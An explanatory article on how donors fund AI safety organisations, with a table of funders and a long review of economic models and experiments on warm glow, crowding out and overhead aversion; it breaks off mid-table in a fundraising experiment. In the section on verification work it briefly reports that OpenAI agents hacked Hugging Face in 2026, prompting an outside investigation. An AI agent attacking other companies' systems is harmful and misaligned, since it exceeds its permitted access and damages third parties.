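# How donors fund AI safety organisations, and why overheads and verification work are harder to fund

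## Who funds AI safety organisations, and what the money pays for

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some of this work happens in governments and some in frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits. For example, Redwood Research designs safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them, and MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Organisations like these have little to sell, so they depend largely on gifts and grants.

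### Overhead and the terms of a grant

Suppose an organisation spends $1 million a year and runs two research projects, each with $400,000 in direct costs (researchers' pay and computing time). The remaining $200,000 is *overhead*, or indirect costs, and pays for rent, a bookkeeper, an administrator and fundraising, which serve both projects. The organisation's *overhead ratio* is overhead as a share of total spending, here 20%. Grant agreements usually use the *indirect cost rate* instead, which is the overhead a grant pays as a percentage of its direct costs. Here, a rate of 25% on both projects would cover all the overhead ($200,000 over $800,000). Both percentages describe the same $200,000, so a reader who confuses them will think the organisation leaner or more wasteful than it is.

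Suppose a donor offers $400,000 for the first project as a *restricted grant*, which the organisation may spend only on a named project or purpose. The grant pays the researchers, but the organisation has to find the project's $100,000 share of rent and administration elsewhere. If a second donor funds the other project on the same terms, the organisation has money for all of its research but none for rent or administration. A restricted grant can include some overhead, though some funders cap the amount. A *general support* grant can be spent on anything within the organisation's mission, including bookkeeping.

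Some general support grants in this field are large. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, received $25.6m in general support over three years from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Outside AI safety, the OpenAI Foundation announced $50m in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

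### Verification work

Verification work means checking claims about AI systems and their developers. If a company says its new model cannot help an amateur break into a computer network, people have to write a test for that claim and run it on the model.

An *audit* examines one model, company or event from outside. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI then brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct the investigation.

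*Evaluation infrastructure* consists of the shared tools, task sets, data formats and staff needed to run tests and compare the results. One example is Cybench, a benchmark for cybersecurity risks that Percy Liang at Stanford University created with support from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes Cybench as a standard part of testing frontier models before release.

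*Monitoring* means tracking the field over time. For example, Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and trends in model capabilities. Coefficient Giving notes that companies often have little commercial reason to produce this kind of data.

None of this is overhead in the accounting sense. For Epoch AI, the dataset is the project, so its cost is a direct cost. The reason to study overheads and verification work together is that we suspect donors would rather pay for a discovery or a new programme than for a finance team or an audit, whose achievements are harder to see. Whether AI safety donors behave this way depends a good deal on who they are.

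### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple have given away more than $4bn and still have roughly $21bn between Moskovitz's own fortune and the foundation. Coefficient's staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than applications. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

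The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about 26% of OpenAI, is far richer and much newer to the field. A tax filing valued its holdings at about $167bn at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41m in grants that year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $40.5m of this went to 208 nonprofits under an initiative for community organisations. Manifund accordingly puts the foundation's AI safety giving for 2025 at zero. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. It had not published a list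 of recipients by 1 November.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors and moves most of its money through recommendations to them. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, alongside animal welfare and other causes. Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a Swedish sister foundation, runs a pooled fund, combining several donors' money and deciding on the grants centrally. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

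The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) initially had one funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A panel of part-time recommenders assesses the applications. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder and put $29.0m into the main round, compared with Tallinn's $34.1m. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, runs a similar process with some of the same backers. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds mostly academic research.

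Small donors can give through Manifund, a website where people post project proposals publicly and anyone can fund them. It moved about $5.9m in 2025, not all of it from small donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a multi-donor fund with about one member of staff, made $1.75m of grants through the site that year.

The table uses Manifund's figures, whose compilers say they are often best guesses based on public information. Besides the funders above, it includes BlueDot, which now makes its own small grants; German investor Jan Beckers's GTR AI Safety Fund; and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

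| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Which figures are estimates | Money that may appear twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2026: Coefficient's projection | Grants to BlueDot, which regrants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2026: Manifund's estimate | None identified |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 2026: target from a hiring page since removed | Coefficient refers donors to its funds |
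| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026: upper limit, all causes | None identified |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | 2026: fundraising plan | None identified |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | 2026: main round only, may change | Moskovitz's share, if Coefficient also counts it |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2026: expected first round | Moskovitz and Long-Term Future Fund money |
| AISTOF | $15m | $40m | Both years | Grants through Manifund |
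| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2026 | None identified |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | 2026: extrapolated from ten months | Money from Coefficient |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10m | 2026: from a pledge of €50m over three to seven years | None identified |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2026: extrapolated from ten months | Grants from AISTOF |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 2026 | Money passed on to Lightcone Commons |

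The rows also mix different stages of giving. Coefficient reports commitments, SFF reports recommendations, and Astralis reports money it has "mobilized". The amount paid can be far less than the amount promised. In late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750m in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200m.

Two totals circulate for Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding, $409m and $351m. Manifund got the $409m by adding up two public grant lists, $324.3m from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0m from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The $351m comes from Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up the field's institutions).

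Coefficient does not reconcile the two numbers, so any explanation is partly inference. Most likely, each includes grants that the other leaves out. The larger number probably includes grants on catastrophic risks in general, made through the GCR fund. The smaller one probably includes AI grants that never reached the public lists, since it already exceeds the total of the AI fund's list. Manifund names several large grants from 2026 that are absent from Coefficient's database, including $160m for Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a still narrower figure of $157m in 2025 for technical AI safety alone, up from $46m the year before.

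The $351m figure is better for measuring growth because Coefficient reports other years on the same basis, with $168m in 2024 and more than $1bn on track for 2026. For comparing Coefficient with other funders, the $409m figure at least comes from the same compilers as the other rows.

### How concentrated the money is

The 2025 column adds up to about $566m, of which Coefficient accounts for 72%, or 69% using the $351m figure, so the choice of scope makes little difference. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85bn, of which Coefficient would supply 54% and the OpenAI Foundation about 13%. These sums are rough and still include the double counting, but funding would remain concentrated in a few funders after any plausible correction.

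The money also comes from fewer people than the number of funding organisations suggests. Coefficient directed more than $1bn across all its causes in 2025, including a little over $200m from donors other than Good Ventures. Assuming its AI grants had the same mix of donors, Tuna and Moskovitz supplied more than half of the total in the 2025 column. Moskovitz has since begun funding SFF and Lightcone Commons too, so a grantee with money from all three sources may have less varied backing than its accounts suggest.

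Coefficient regards the concentration of AI safety funding as a problem. In 2025 it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, which gives other donors more influence than their totals imply. For example, an organisation that has reached a 50% limit on funding from Good Ventures must raise a dollar elsewhere for each further dollar it accepts from Good Ventures.

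The funders' fortunes may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation clearly is, since almost all of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A crash in AI valuations could therefore lead several funders in the table to give less in the same year.

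### Professional grantmakers and individual donors

Most research on charitable giving has studied individuals giving their own money, often in small amounts, but professional grantmakers distribute most AI safety money. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, and they can read a grantee's budget, question its managers and follow up the next year. Someone who gives $200 on a website will probably do none of this, and an overhead ratio may be one of the few numbers they see.

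The difference between expert and amateur donors is easy to exaggerate. The blogger thezvi, who has served three times as a recommender for SFF, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, and that relying on rules of thumb was inevitable. A hurried expert might use a low overhead ratio as one such rule, much as an amateur would. Some donors also fit neither description. Coefficient advises more than 20 individuals who give significant sums to AI safety and make their own choices with the help of professional recommendations.

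Individual donors may soon matter much more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a promise worth about $37.8bn at the company's valuation in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder). Anthropic has since listed its shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy, though Stan stresses that this is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The projection covers every cause, and nobody knows what fraction will reach AI safety.

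If donors in this field avoid paying for overhead and verification, the effect depends on which donors do so. Manifund's whole platform moved about 1% of the money in the 2025 column, though the true share of small donors is higher by an unknown amount because the column omits gifts made directly to organisations. If only small donors dislike paying for bookkeepers and audits, their dislike can explain very little about the field's finances today, and a shortage of money for evaluators would need another cause. One possible cause is a shortage of grantmakers' time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main limit on its own growth. If professional grantmakers share the dislike, even mildly, the consequences are larger, because one organisation directs more than half of the money.

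## Why people give: altruism, warm glow and recognition

A donor who cares only about results has no reason to prefer paying a researcher over paying a bookkeeper if the results are the same. Donors might well have a preference if they also want to feel that their money did something good, or want other people to notice the gift. Economists have a model of these motives that is simple enough to work through by hand, and have run experiments to separate them.

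### Giving to a public good

A *public good* benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a nonprofit publishes a better way to detect deception in AI models, everyone who uses those models can gain, including people who didn't donate. Economists treat most charity as a public good too. Anyone who cares about hungry children is better off when somebody feeds them, no matter who pays.

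Suppose a donor has an income w, spends x on herself and gives g, so that x + g = w. Everyone else gives H, so total giving is G = g + H. Under *pure altruism* she cares about her own consumption and total giving, so her satisfaction is U(x, G). Her gift counts only as part of G, because a dollar from her does as much good as a dollar from a stranger.

Adding others' gifts, H, to both sides of the donor's budget gives x + G = w + H, where x is her own consumption, G is the total given to the public good and w is her income. She is in effect dividing w + H between x and G, except that she cannot take back what others gave. If her income falls by 10 and others give 10 more, w + H stays the same, so she wants the same x and G as before.

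For example, suppose her income is 100, others give 20, and U = ln x + ln G. (The logarithm, ln, means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before.) The two terms have equal weight, so she wants to split the combined 120 evenly, with 60 for herself and 60 for the charity. Others have given 20, so she gives 40. Now suppose the government taxes her 10 and gives it to the charity. Her income is 90, the charity gets 30 from elsewhere, and the sum is still 120. She still wants an even split, so she gives 30. Her gift falls by the full 10, and the charity still receives 60. This fall in one donor's gift when someone else pays for the same thing is called *crowding out*, and here it is complete.

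Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving income between donors also fails to raise the total given. Suppose Ann loses 10 of income and Ben gains it. If Ann then gives 10 less and Ben gives 10 more, Ann has 10 less income but others give 10 more, and the reverse is true for Ben. For each of them, income plus others' gifts adds up to the same sum as before, so neither wants to change anything further. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended the result to a more general model, in which a small redistribution among existing donors leaves the total unchanged. The redistribution has to be small because nobody can give less than zero. If a donor gives 40, taxing her 50 and passing it to the charity would wipe out her gift and leave the charity 10 better off.

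In AI safety, the money others give usually doesn't come from taxing the donor, so her income stays the same when they give more. If her income is 100, others give 20, and she wants to split the combined 120 equally between her own spending and AI safety, she gives 40 and safety work receives 60. If a new foundation then gives 10, she has 130 to split, wants 65 for each, and cuts her gift to 35. The foundation's 10 raises total funding by only 5. The effect reverses when grantees limit the share of their funding that can come from one funder, because a new funder's money then lets the main funder give more.

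Pure altruists also give too little by their own standards. Ten donors with incomes of 100, the preferences above and no outside help would each give about 9, for a total of 91. If they could all commit to giving the same amount, each would choose to give 50, for a total of 500.

The prediction fails in a large population. The donor in the example stops giving once others give 100, and *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that the predicted fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows. But most American households give something each year, and average giving is nearly 2% of income, according to *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013). This suggests that people get something else out of giving.

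Cornes and Itaya (2004) show in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* that when there are several public goods to fund, voluntary giving typically produces the wrong mix of them as well as too little in total. A field could therefore have too few audits relative to research even if no donor found audits dull.

### Adding warm glow

*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) models donors who get private satisfaction from giving, which Andreoni calls *warm glow*. A donor with only this motive has preferences U(x, g), where x is their own consumption and g is their gift, and does not care about G, the total the charity receives. *Impure altruism* combines warm glow with concern for that total, as U(x, G, g).

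Suppose the donor's preferences are now U = ln x + ln G + ln g. She raises her gift until one more dollar is worth as much to her given away as kept:

1/(100 − g) = 1/(20 + g) + 1/g

The left side is the value of a dollar spent on herself. On the right, 1/(20 + g) is the value to her of the charity having another dollar, and 1/g is the glow. She gives about 63.8. After the tax of 10, the equation becomes 1/(90 − g) = 1/(30 + g) + 1/g, and her gift falls by 7.7 to about 56.1. Crowding out is therefore about 77%, and the charity's total rises from 83.8 to 86.1. Paying a tax gives her no glow, so she does not treat it as a full substitute for a gift.

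The table adds a donor with warm glow alone (U = ln x + ln g) and the case of the new foundation.

| Motive | Gift at the start | After a tax of 10 on the donor, passed to the charity | After 10 from a new foundation, no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Impure altruism | 63.8 | 56.1 | 62.6 |
| Warm glow alone | 50 | 45 | 50 |

The changes along each row are more informative than the differences in starting gifts, since adding a reason to give makes the donor more generous. After the tax, even the donor with warm glow alone gives 5 less, because she is poorer. So if an experimenter takes money from people, passes it to a charity and finds that their gifts fall by less than the full amount, the result rules out pure altruism but does not show whether the donors care about the charity. Money from a new foundation is a cleaner test, because a donor with warm glow alone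 does not change her gift in response.

Crowding out also depends on how much others already give. If their giving rises from 20 to 200, the pure altruist gives nothing. The impure altruist still gives about 54.9, and the tax of 10 now lowers her gift by only 6. The charity already has plenty of money, so her reason for giving another dollar is mostly the warm glow rather than concern for the charity.

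### Experiments on motives

*An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (Crumpler and Grossman, 2008) describes an experiment designed to remove altruism as a reason to give. Each of 144 students at a Minnesota university picked one of ten charities to receive $10 from the experimenters, and got another $10 to keep or give to that charity. For every dollar a student gave, the experimenters cut their own donation by a dollar, so the charity received exactly $10 whatever the student did. (In the last session both sums were $15.) A pure altruist would keep everything. Among the 102 students who showed that they understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the money. In comparable experiments where gifts added to the charity's income, people gave 30% to 50%.

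The 20% is better read as an upper limit on warm glow than as a measurement of it, so it doesn't show that warm glow accounts for about half of giving. A student's gift also saved the experimenters money, and some students may have given to be kind to them or to do what they thought the experimenters wanted. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge both possibilities. A later paper, *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011), repeated the design and added a treatment in which the experimenters themselves received the gifts. In the version later published in *Theory and Decision*, people gave the experimenters about as much as they gave the charity under the original rules.

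In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) used brain scans to look for pure altruism and warm glow. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them during transfers involving the women's accounts and a local food bank. Half of the transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse the rest. When the food bank gained from a compulsory transfer, activity rose in a brain region that also responds when people receive money themselves. Ten of the women responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own, and they gave in 58% of the voluntary choices that cost them money, compared with 31% for the other nine. This fits pure altruism, since these women's brains responded to the food bank's gains even when they had no say in them.

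The women also reported about 10% more satisfaction with voluntary transfers than with compulsory ones. Several reward-related brain regions were more active during voluntary transfers too, even after adjusting for the money each side received. Harbaugh and colleagues take this as support for warm glow, but the women may equally have enjoyed having a choice, and 19 people is a small sample. When they had a choice, the women refused 55% of the transfers that would have cost them money, so the food bank's expected gain was 10% lower than when transfers were compulsory.

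Other researchers have measured crowding out directly, with widely varying results. Andreoni found crowding out of about 72% in a laboratory experiment in 1993. Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2002 with two measurements, one showing complete crowding out and one close to Andreoni's figure. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated it in 2004 and found complete crowding out. Gronberg and colleagues (2012) found 90%. Studies of real donations usually find far less. A review by Richard Steinberg estimated that a dollar of government spending reduces donations by between half a cent and 35 cents, and a few studies have found that donations rise.

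People may also fail to notice that a tax is funding the charity. In an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), each subject started with either $18, with $2 going to a charity, or $15, with $5 going to the charity. Subjects who were told only these amounts gave the same in both cases. Others received the same amounts but were told that they had started with $20 and paid a tax to the charity. Their giving fell by a dollar for each extra dollar of tax, which is complete crowding out. The researchers took this as evidence for warm glow, reasoning that people who can see the tax count it as their own gift.

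Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, suspected that some of the disagreement arose because each study had measured crowding out at a single level of other people's giving. If donors are impure altruists, crowding out should be greater for a poor charity than for a rich one. To test this, they paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The student could give money for books, which the Red Cross would hand to the child. A foundation gave a fixed amount and nobody else gave, so each student faced a tiny charity with one other donor.

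Each student made six decisions, one of which the experimenters carried out at random. In one, the foundation gave $4 and the student had $46. In another, the foundation gave $10 and the student had $40, as if a $6 tax had paid for the increase. Students cut their gifts by 94 cents for each dollar moved, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding out. The experimenters then made the same $6 shift with the foundation starting at $28, and crowding out was 77%. (The match with the worked example is a coincidence.)

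Some students gave everything or nothing, which distorts these averages. Correcting for this raises the two figures to 97% and 82%. The evidence that crowding out fell is only suggestive (p = 0.07). It is stronger for increases in the foundation's gift that cost the student nothing, where crowding out fell from 64% to about 42% (p = 0.013). Overall the pattern fits impure altruism, although someone who had run only the low-level test would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

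However, altruism had far more weight than warm glow when Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted a version of the model to all the decisions. The weights were 0.594 and 0.021, so warm glow made up about 3% of the total weight on giving. When they fitted the model to each student separately, they classed 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as moved by warm glow alone. They could not classify the other seven, who gave everything or nothing too often.

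These results are hard to reconcile with a large role for warm glow in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment. When the charity's total is fixed, the model predicts that students give 0.021/(1 − 0.594) of their money, or about 5%, but Crumpler and Grossman observed 20%. Kindness to the experimenters could explain part of the difference. So could a few students with a strong warm glow, since an average weight would not show them. The experiments also used different charities, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn that preferences for one cause may not apply to another. Their estimates may suit humanitarian charities better than gifts to a donor's old university.

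None of these experiments involved AI safety donors, but the model gives a rough idea of what to expect from them. For the children's books, the fitted weights imply that once others have given more than about $62, warm glow is practically the only reason left to give another dollar. On this model, someone adding $200 to the roughly $566m that AI safety received in 2025 would be giving almost entirely for the warm glow. The conclusion is much weaker if the donor is thinking of one Manifund project that is $5,000 short, because her $200 then visibly changes the total she cares about.

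### Recognition

Unlike warm glow, recognition requires other people to know about the gift. The experiments above mostly kept gifts anonymous, so they largely exclude recognition. Crumpler and Grossman came closest to including it, though by accident. In their first two sessions, students could have their names listed as donors, and 77% of those who understood the rules gave something. In the later sessions they could not, and 51% gave. But the later sessions also added a short quiz making clear that a gift would not change what the charity received, so the fall could be due to either change.

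Two models from the 1990s treat recognition as a separate motive for giving. In *A Signaling Explanation for Charity* (1996), Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad start from the fact that people cannot see how much money others have. Rich people can more easily afford large gifts, so a published gift is credible evidence of wealth, and it is a more socially acceptable way to show wealth than disclosing a bank balance. The theory explains why so few donors to universities and orchestras choose to be anonymous. It also gives another reason why tax-funded spending only partly crowds out private giving. Paying a tax that everyone pays does not set a donor apart, so it cannot replace a gift made to show wealth.

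William Harbaugh, who later led the brain-scanning study, put prestige and warm glow into one model in *What Do Donations Buy?* (1998). In the model, prestige depends on what the charity publishes about a gift, and warm glow depends on the amount given. If a university lists its donors in two bands, $500 to $999 and $1,000 or more, a gift of $990 earns the same listing as a gift of $500. A donor who wants prestige therefore has reason to drop to $500 or stretch to $1,000, while someone who gives only for the warm glow has no reason to care about the bands. Harbaugh found that lawyers' gifts to their old law school clustered at the bottom of the bands, as the model predicts, and he attributed a substantial part of their giving to prestige.

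Andreoni and Payne point out that onlookers may also draw conclusions about the giver's character rather than her wealth. They add that people rarely give unless asked, so some apparent generosity may be reluctance to refuse a friend or colleague. In either case, it matters what other people can see. This may partly explain why donors are reluctant to pay for overhead, since a bookkeeper's salary doesn't carry the donor's name as a fellowship often does.

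### Donors who spread their gifts

People's motives affect where they give as well as how much. Suppose two charities do the same work, but a matching scheme adds 50 cents to each dollar given to only one of them. A donor with $100 who cares only about the work should give it all to the matched charity, because that delivers $150, while splitting it equally delivers $125.

In *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving*, Null (2011) offered more than 200 real donors a choice of similar charities, with gifts matched at rates that could differ between charities. Most donors gave to several charities even when the rates differed, and so lost matching funds worth 25% of their gifts.

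An earlier version of the paper names the charities as CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America, which all work on poverty abroad, and reports that 70% of the donors gave to more than one of them. When one charity's matching rate rose, most donors moved some money towards it but few moved everything. Donors may get a separate warm glow from each gift, or they may have been hedging because they were unsure how much good each charity would do. To distinguish these explanations, Null added choices with uncertain matching rates. About a third of the donors who split their gifts avoided risk in those choices, and she attributes the behaviour of the other two-thirds to warm glow. The published version is more cautious, calling its evidence on causes suggestive. Matching rates are also an artificial proxy for doing good, though an unusually clear one. Only 40% of the donors would pay to learn which charity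 had the highest rate.

In the earlier version, total giving also rose by 8% when donors could earmark money for a particular programme. More than half of those who gave more also agreed to let the charity move the money elsewhere. They seem to have enjoyed choosing a programme without much minding whether the charity kept to their choice, which makes distrust of the charity's judgement a less likely explanation for the increase. If AI safety funders are at all similar, some of the restrictions in their grant agreements may matter less to them than the wording implies.

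### What produces the glow

In the model, warm glow depends only on g, the size of the gift, so a dollar for rent produces as much of it as a dollar for research. The model therefore cannot by itself explain why a donor would avoid paying for overhead or audits. Explaining that requires a further assumption about which gifts feel good, and the standard experiments do not provide one.

Andreoni listed social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible motives alongside warm glow. These can hardly be distinguished in a model with a single term for the gift, but they lead to different behaviour. A person who feels guilty unless she gives a tenth of her income may not care what the money buys. Someone moved by sympathy may want to picture the person she is helping, and it is easier to picture a child who has lost her home than future users of an AI system.

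The glow may also depend on whether the donor thinks her gift works. Wu, Owen and Videras (2011), in *More Information Is Not Always Better*, surveyed people about actions they took for the environment. People more often took the actions they believed had a larger effect, whether or not those beliefs were correct. If charitable gifts work the same way, a donor who believes that overhead is waste will get less satisfaction from paying for it, and correcting the belief might restore the satisfaction. A donor who likes to picture a researcher at work would be harder to persuade to fund overhead. Such surveys cannot prove that beliefs cause the glow, since people may also convince themselves that whatever they already do is effective.

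### Giving away someone else's money

Unlike the donor in the model, a grantmaker at a foundation does not give up her own consumption, so she does not face the trade-off between x and g that every calculation above depends on. Her salary is the same whether she recommends $1m or $10m, and she often has a budget that the foundation means to spend anyway. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz do give their own money, and warm glow may be part of why they have committed billions, but the Coefficient Giving staff who choose the grants may not feel it.

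If warm glow does affect grantmakers, it affects which grants they make more than how much they give in total. Null's main task is the nearest experimental parallel, because her donors also divided a fixed sum among charities, and many accepted worse results in order to spread it. Harbaugh's brain scans are weaker evidence: free choice seemed to add satisfaction beyond the money involved, and grantmakers have plenty of choice. But unlike the subjects in either study, grantmakers have to write up their reasons for a colleague to criticise and look at last year's grants before making this year's, which should limit how far they can please themselves. This scrutiny could also make recognition more important, because their colleagues and the rest of the field can see their choices.

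Scharf (2013), in *Impure prosocial motivation in charity provision*, shows in a theoretical model that the wrong charities can survive if the people providing charitable services are themselves motivated by warm glow. In her model, donors who choose freely can correct this better than governments, which need verifiable results. This makes the motives of whoever is choosing more important, but the model is about charity providers and does not establish what motivates grantmakers.

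A small donor who divides $100 among three similar charities is probably not maximising results, because $100 is too little to change what another dollar would achieve at any of them. The same inference does not hold for a large foundation that funds many groups. No single grantee could make good use of Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety budget, so Coefficient would have to spread its money widely even if everyone on its staff were a pure altruist.

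## Why donors avoid paying for overhead

*Overhead aversion* is donors' tendency to give less when more of the money goes to overhead, even if the results are the same. Many people distrust how charities spend money. Nearly two-thirds of Americans believe that nonprofits spend too much on administration, according to IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* (2017). Distrust is one of four possible explanations for overhead aversion, and they call for different remedies.

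Donors cannot see how well a charity is run, so they may take high overhead as a sign that its managers are careless or overpay themselves. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, economist Uri Gneezy gives the example of a donor who gives $1,000 to a children's charity, boards a plane the next morning and passes its chief executive in first class. If this is why donors dislike overhead, good evidence that the charity is competent should reassure them.

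Overhead also raises the price of helping. If a charity spends a share o of each gift on overhead, a donor must give 1/(1 − o) dollars to put one dollar into its programmes. The price is $1.25 at 20% overhead and $2 at 50%. Burton Weisbrod and Nestor Dominguez, who proposed this measure in 1986, also allowed for tax relief. Hung, Lu and Hung (2025), in *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?*, give their formula as

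price = (1 − T) / (1 − (A + F))

where T is the donor's marginal income tax rate, and A and F are the shares of the charity's spending that go to administration and fundraising. A donor who deducts her gift at a 30% tax rate pays 0.70/0.80, or about 88 cents, for a dollar of programme spending at a charity with 20% overhead. She might give less to a charity with a higher price even if she trusts its managers completely.

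A third possibility is that the overhead ratio is the easiest number to compare. Few people know whether five lives saved per $1,000 is a good result, but anyone can see that 60% is a large share to spend on administration.

Donors may also want their own money to reach the people it is meant to help. Such a donor can accept that a charity needs an accountant and still prefer that somebody else pay for one, because she gets more personal satisfaction from paying for a meal than from paying part of a salary.

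### Why the ratio misleads

Suppose charity A spends 10% of donations on overhead and needs $50 of programme money to help one person, while charity B spends 30% on overhead and needs $20. With a $1,000 gift, A spends $900 on its programme and helps 18 people, while B spends $700 and helps 35.

The price formula also makes the wrong charity look better here, since a dollar of programme spending costs $1.11 at A and $1.43 at B. The formula leaves out what that spending achieves. Multiplying the price by the programme cost per person gives the full cost of helping one person, which is about $56 at A and $29 at B. B remains the better choice until its programme cost rises to about $39 per person.

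Differences in overhead are also small compared with differences in what programmes achieve. Increasing overhead from 10% to 30% raises the cost of helping someone by 29%. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that some charities save lives up to a thousand times more cheaply than others. It adds that studies have not found a correlation between overhead and cost-effectiveness, perhaps because competent staff and self-evaluation cost money but improve the work.

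Another problem with the overhead ratio is that it describes average spending, which may differ from how an organisation would spend a new donation. If an organisation with $200,000 of overhead in a $1 million budget receives another $100,000, it may not need a second bookkeeper, and the whole gift could go to research. For this reason, *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014) says that donors should look at changes in overhead costs rather than their level.

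The same arithmetic complicates research on donors. If the organisation's income doubles and its overhead stays at $200,000, its overhead ratio falls from 20% to 10%. A researcher comparing charities could therefore find that low overhead ratios go with large donations even if no donor had looked at the ratios. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the overhead.

### The overhead-free experiments

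Gneezy and colleagues first asked 449 undergraduates in southern California which of two charities should receive $100, and carried out one student's choice. Kids Korps USA encourages young people to volunteer, and charity: water provides clean water in developing countries. Gifts to Kids Korps carried no overhead. For charity: water, the experimenters randomly assigned each student an overhead level and actually deducted it from the gift, so at 50% the charity would receive only $50.

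With no overhead, 73% of students chose charity: water, compared with 67% at 5% overhead and 49% at 50%. The drop at 5% is small enough to be chance, but the drop at 50% is not. Two more groups had the same overhead levels but learned that someone else had already covered the cost, so every dollar would go to charity: water. When the 50% overhead was covered, 71% chose the charity, almost the same as with no overhead.

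Gneezy and colleagues conclude that donors want to feel that their own gift makes a difference. They reject the explanation that the students took 50% overhead as a sign of waste, because then the students should have avoided the charity whoever paid the overhead. However, covering the overhead also halved the price of giving, since a student's choice now delivered $100 to charity: water instead of $50. That would also have attracted donors who cared only about how much money reached the cause. The laboratory result counts against the waste explanation, but it doesn't show whether the students responded to the lower price of giving or to the wish for their own money to reach the cause.

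The second experiment does more to separate them. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years, asking for $20, $50 or $100 towards projects costing $20,000 each. The experimenters randomly divided the recipients into four groups of 10,000. The control letter contained only the request. The other three letters each mentioned $10,000 from a private donor, but gave it a different use:

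- In the seed letter, the $10,000 was a first contribution to the project.
- In the match letter, the donor would add a dollar for every dollar given, up to $10,000.
- In the overhead letter, the $10,000 covered all the overhead costs of raising the money.

| Letter | Recipients who gave | Average gift | Sum raised from recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.36% | $23.93 | $8,040 |
| Seed | 4.75% | $27.83 | $13,220 |
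| Match | 4.41% | $27.69 | $12,210 |
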